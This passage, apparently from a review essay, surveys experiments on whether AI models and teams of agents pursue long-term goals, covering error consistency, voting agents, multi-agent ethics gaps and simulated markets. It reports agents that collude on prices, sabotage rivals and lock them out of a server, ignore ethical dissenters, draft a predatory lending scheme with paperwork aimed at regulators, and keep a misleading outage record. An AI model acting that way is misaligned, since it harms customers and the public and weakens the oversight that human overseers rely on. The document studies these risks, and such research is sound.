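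Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used measurements instead of opinions. They gave AI models the same tasks at least 30 times each and divided the errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

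They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This was true even among attempts at the same question, although longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

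These results are weak evidence about whether an AI system would pursue a distant goal. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* objects that a model with almost no errors would count as highly incoherent if the few it made were random. One of the Hot Mess researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name for consistency across attempts, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. The team then revised its blog post. The Hot Mess method also requires a known right answer, so it can't easily detect hidden goals, and the models tested date from 2025.

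The experiments are more informative about a firm of copies. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt. They chose this as an extreme example, but it shows that copies don't always act alike. They also averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. Suppose one copy's squared error is 17, of which 16 comes from variance and 1 from bias. If 32 copies average their answers, variance falls to 0.5, and its share of the error drops from 94% to 33%. The group's error is much smaller, but most of it is now bias. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical when actions can't be undone. Where it does work, incoherence would be less of a safeguard in a well-organised firm of copies than in a single copy.

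### What the other side now has to explain

Grace and Young later restated the argument from corporations as a request that anyone who thinks competent AI systems with bad goals threaten humanity explain why corporations don't. Critics have answers, but some are better supported than others. Computers can clearly run faster and in larger numbers than people. It is still a prediction that copies will cooperate almost perfectly, or that AI systems will gain a lead no rival can close. Firms also partly determine whether people can refuse to take part, because a company that replaces its staff with AI can still require several people to approve anything dangerous.

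## What experiments with teams of AI agents show

Suppose a team of AI agents seemed to be working toward an outcome years away. To show that the goal belonged to the team, an experimenter would have to show that nobody had put it in the instructions and that no member held it when tested alone. The experimenter would also have to change the distant outcome and see whether the team acted differently now. According to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), any claim that something is goal-directed depends on a comparison of this kind.

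Most experiments so far don't show teams of AI agents pursuing long-term goals. They show something weaker, either that teams can finish very long tasks or that they behave worse than their members do alone. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) offers a mathematical way to tell an integrated group from a loose collection of agents, but even a perfectly integrated group could be pursuing a short-term goal.

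### Long tasks

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. An AI model that makes one mistake per thousand moves will almost certainly fail.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues gave every move to a separate agent running gpt-4.1-mini, a small model. Each agent saw the current position, the previous move and a written strategy, and replied with the next move and the position it would produce. For each move, the system collected answers until one led every other by three votes. It threw out answers that were very long or badly formatted, because models tend to produce those when their reasoning has gone wrong.

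If each answer is right with probability p, the winning answer must lead by k votes, and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k). With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, so the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is about 99.9%. This assumes the agents' mistakes are independent, since copies that all made the same mistake would outvote the right answer. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. The full system then solved the whole puzzle without an error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

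Each agent considered only the next move, but together they reached an outcome a million moves away. People had supplied the goal, the strategy and the division into steps. Someone would have had to rewrite the instructions to get the disks onto a different peg.

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds, and nobody could write out the strategy for solving it in advance. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents proved that the equations can break down this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages.

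According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the agents worked largely autonomously. That is a fair description of the mathematics, and the agents also did an enormous amount of planning, but people made the strategic decisions and kept adjusting the goal. They chose the problems and asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to disprove it. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from other famous problems, gave them the new result, and later passed each group's best ideas to the others.

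### Teams that behave worse than their members

Shen and colleagues compared how single agents and AI organizations built from the same model handled 12 tasks. Ten took place in a simulated consultancy, where managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and one of them wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based each of these scenarios on conduct that a US federal agency had acted against, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among several coders. One team built a news recommender, and the other built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, given that treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

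AI graders scored the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, defined as how well each proposal followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The researchers measured the programs' results directly, using figures such as the number of article views and the share of recommended articles that were misinformation.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics. Across the ten consultancy scenarios, the single agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher. Some of the gap came from refusals, which score very well on ethics and were more common with single agents. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote each one, and they also preferred the single agent's, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to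 1.

In one scenario, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans and noted that its most profitable customers were often poor or minority households that refinanced and paid late fees. The single agent refused to target these households and instead proposed helping customers improve their finances. Shen and colleagues report that it scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, while the organization of agents scored 0.8 and 0.35. One organization's proposal targeted low-income postal areas, offered loans designed for repeated refinancing, and included a plan for paperwork to satisfy regulators.

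The transcripts suggest two causes. One is that dividing the work hides the overall constraints. An agent assigned only to project revenue can do so without considering who will be harmed, and limits the manager leaves out of its instructions tend to be lost. In one run of the news task, an agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more they looked like misinformation. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent's program.

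The other cause is that members fail to correct each other. When consultants raised ethical concerns, colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, one coder approved a plan to maximise misinformation even though its own algorithm was more balanced. Every piece of code needed a colleague's approval, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. Shen and colleagues say that simple forms of added review do not close the gap, but they give no separate figures.

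The agents may have cut off dissenters because each had a piece of work to finish and stopped writing to colleagues who weren't helping. This is a simpler explanation than an organization protecting its goal, though it looks that way. The effect is still worrying for anyone who expects a firm's members to balk at a catastrophe, because the agents that refused did not stop the others.

Other experiments have found that groups do worse than one agent with the same information. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts favouring the better one were split among the agents. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. With most models, groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, although groups running the newer Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time.

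*Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes five agents at a simulated repair company who settled on a misleading record of an outage and kept it after all five had seen decisive evidence against it. A single agent in the same scenario did not do this. But the author had tried several other scenarios in which the team behaved well, so the result shows that such failures can happen, not that they are common.

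The gap that Shen and colleagues found also depends on the model. They repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how much an organization's score differed from a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
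| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap on the first two tasks. On the news task, single agents and organizations became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap remained. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini often couldn't format its emails correctly.

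The researchers sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 AI agents and various chains of command. They found that how ethically a consultancy acted depended mainly on how many of its agents had instructions to ignore ethics, and much less on how it was organized.

The researchers designed the tasks to make profit and ethics conflict, so the results don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary work. Only one person rated each of the 74 proposals. The experiment also couldn't have revealed agents pursuing a long-term goal, because the client supplied the goal, the work ended with one proposal or program, and the business graders asked how much value a proposal would create in the next three months.

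### Groups that settle on something their members don't prefer

Larger groups of agents can reach an outcome that nobody asked for. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents choose between two words, such as "her" and "his". Each agent gained points for matching its partner's word, lost points otherwise, and remembered its last five rounds. Nearly every population settled on a single word, even though nothing rewarded agreement across the whole population.

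The researchers tested four models on 11 pairs of words. They simulated large populations using each model's measured probabilities of choosing either word. Groups sometimes exaggerated their members' initial preference, developed a preference when members had almost none, or even reversed the initial preference. For example, Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, a population that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a test on a small team may not predict what a large one will do.

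In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, usually with 50 agents. At each step, one agent saw which side each of the others supported and then chose a side. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

One formula fitted nearly all the results. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1], where m runs from −1, when everyone supports the second opinion, to +1, when everyone supports the first. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning toward the first opinion. If β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. When 95% of the group supports the second, it chooses the first only 4% of the time, so a group that starts with such a large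 majority for the second opinion will probably keep it, even though its agents lean toward the first.

According to the formula, groups can get stuck this way on over 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for the Gemini model tested and about 30% for the ChatGPT model. Outsiders can also push a group into this state. In one case, the researchers took a group of 50, added 35 agents that never changed their minds, then removed them, and the group kept its new opinion. On renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion even after facing 225 such agents.

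This is the closest either study comes to showing a group with an aim of its own, because the opinion outlasts its cause and runs against what the members would otherwise choose. But an opinion can last without the group doing anything to pursue or protect it. De Marzo and colleagues compare the group to a magnet that stays magnetised, and a magnet does nothing to prepare for the next attempt to flip it. In both studies, "misalignment" also means only that a group departs from its own members' leanings. That departure may be good, bad or trivial, as with the opinion pair that set cats against dogs.

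### Simulated firms and markets

A market gives agents more reason to think ahead. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market where each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Keeping prices high means giving up some sales now to avoid a price war later, so the agents were looking ahead, but each did so individually. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin".

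Another of these experiments bears on the hope that short-horizon systems won't seek power. Three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage each other over four hours. They stopped each other's processes, and some locked the others out of the server. Control of the server was an instrumental goal, useful even for a task lasting a few hours. With the newest model, Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

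Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Each had ten agents with lasting memories, who could pass laws by vote and would die if they ran out of energy. The towns differed only in the AI model. All ten Claude agents survived and committed no crimes. The Grok agents all died within four days, after widespread violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents also all died, without casting a vote. The Gemini agents all survived despite constant crime.

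A fifth town mixed the models, and three of its agents survived. This town came closest to a shared project that nobody had assigned. The survivors spent several days preparing for a new member called Lux, who never arrived, with a welcome procedure and a public letter. The project involved planning only days ahead, and the agents had proposed it and voted for it themselves, so it wasn't a goal that only the group as a whole had.

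Running a business for longer is hard for an agent, even when it has been told to do so. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) put a single agent in charge of a simulated startup for 500 days, and most of the leading models they tested struggled to avoid bankruptcy. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026) treats keeping plans consistent across a simulated company as an unsolved problem, and proposes a framework to help a team operate for one year.

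In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents run the farms, roasters and shops of a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days, each trying to maximise its own net income. The setup resembles the market of short-horizon traders described earlier, but the benchmark scores only one roaster's income, so it can't show whether the market as a whole pursues a goal.

The experiment in *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the pump company's factory. Its agents hold permanent jobs in a simulated online shop, where advertising can lose money at first but make products easier to find later. When given explicit long-term guidance, the agents kept experimenting with advertising despite weak early returns, as a firm with a long-term goal would. The long-term goal therefore again came from outside the group.

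*MiniCorp* could support a better test because it can save the company's state and replay it under different decisions. An experimenter could remove the long-term guidance, change the agents' forecast of what early advertising will eventually earn, and see whether the company's spending changes. If spending changed, and each agent questioned alone cared only about the current round, the long-term goal would have to come from how the company was organised.
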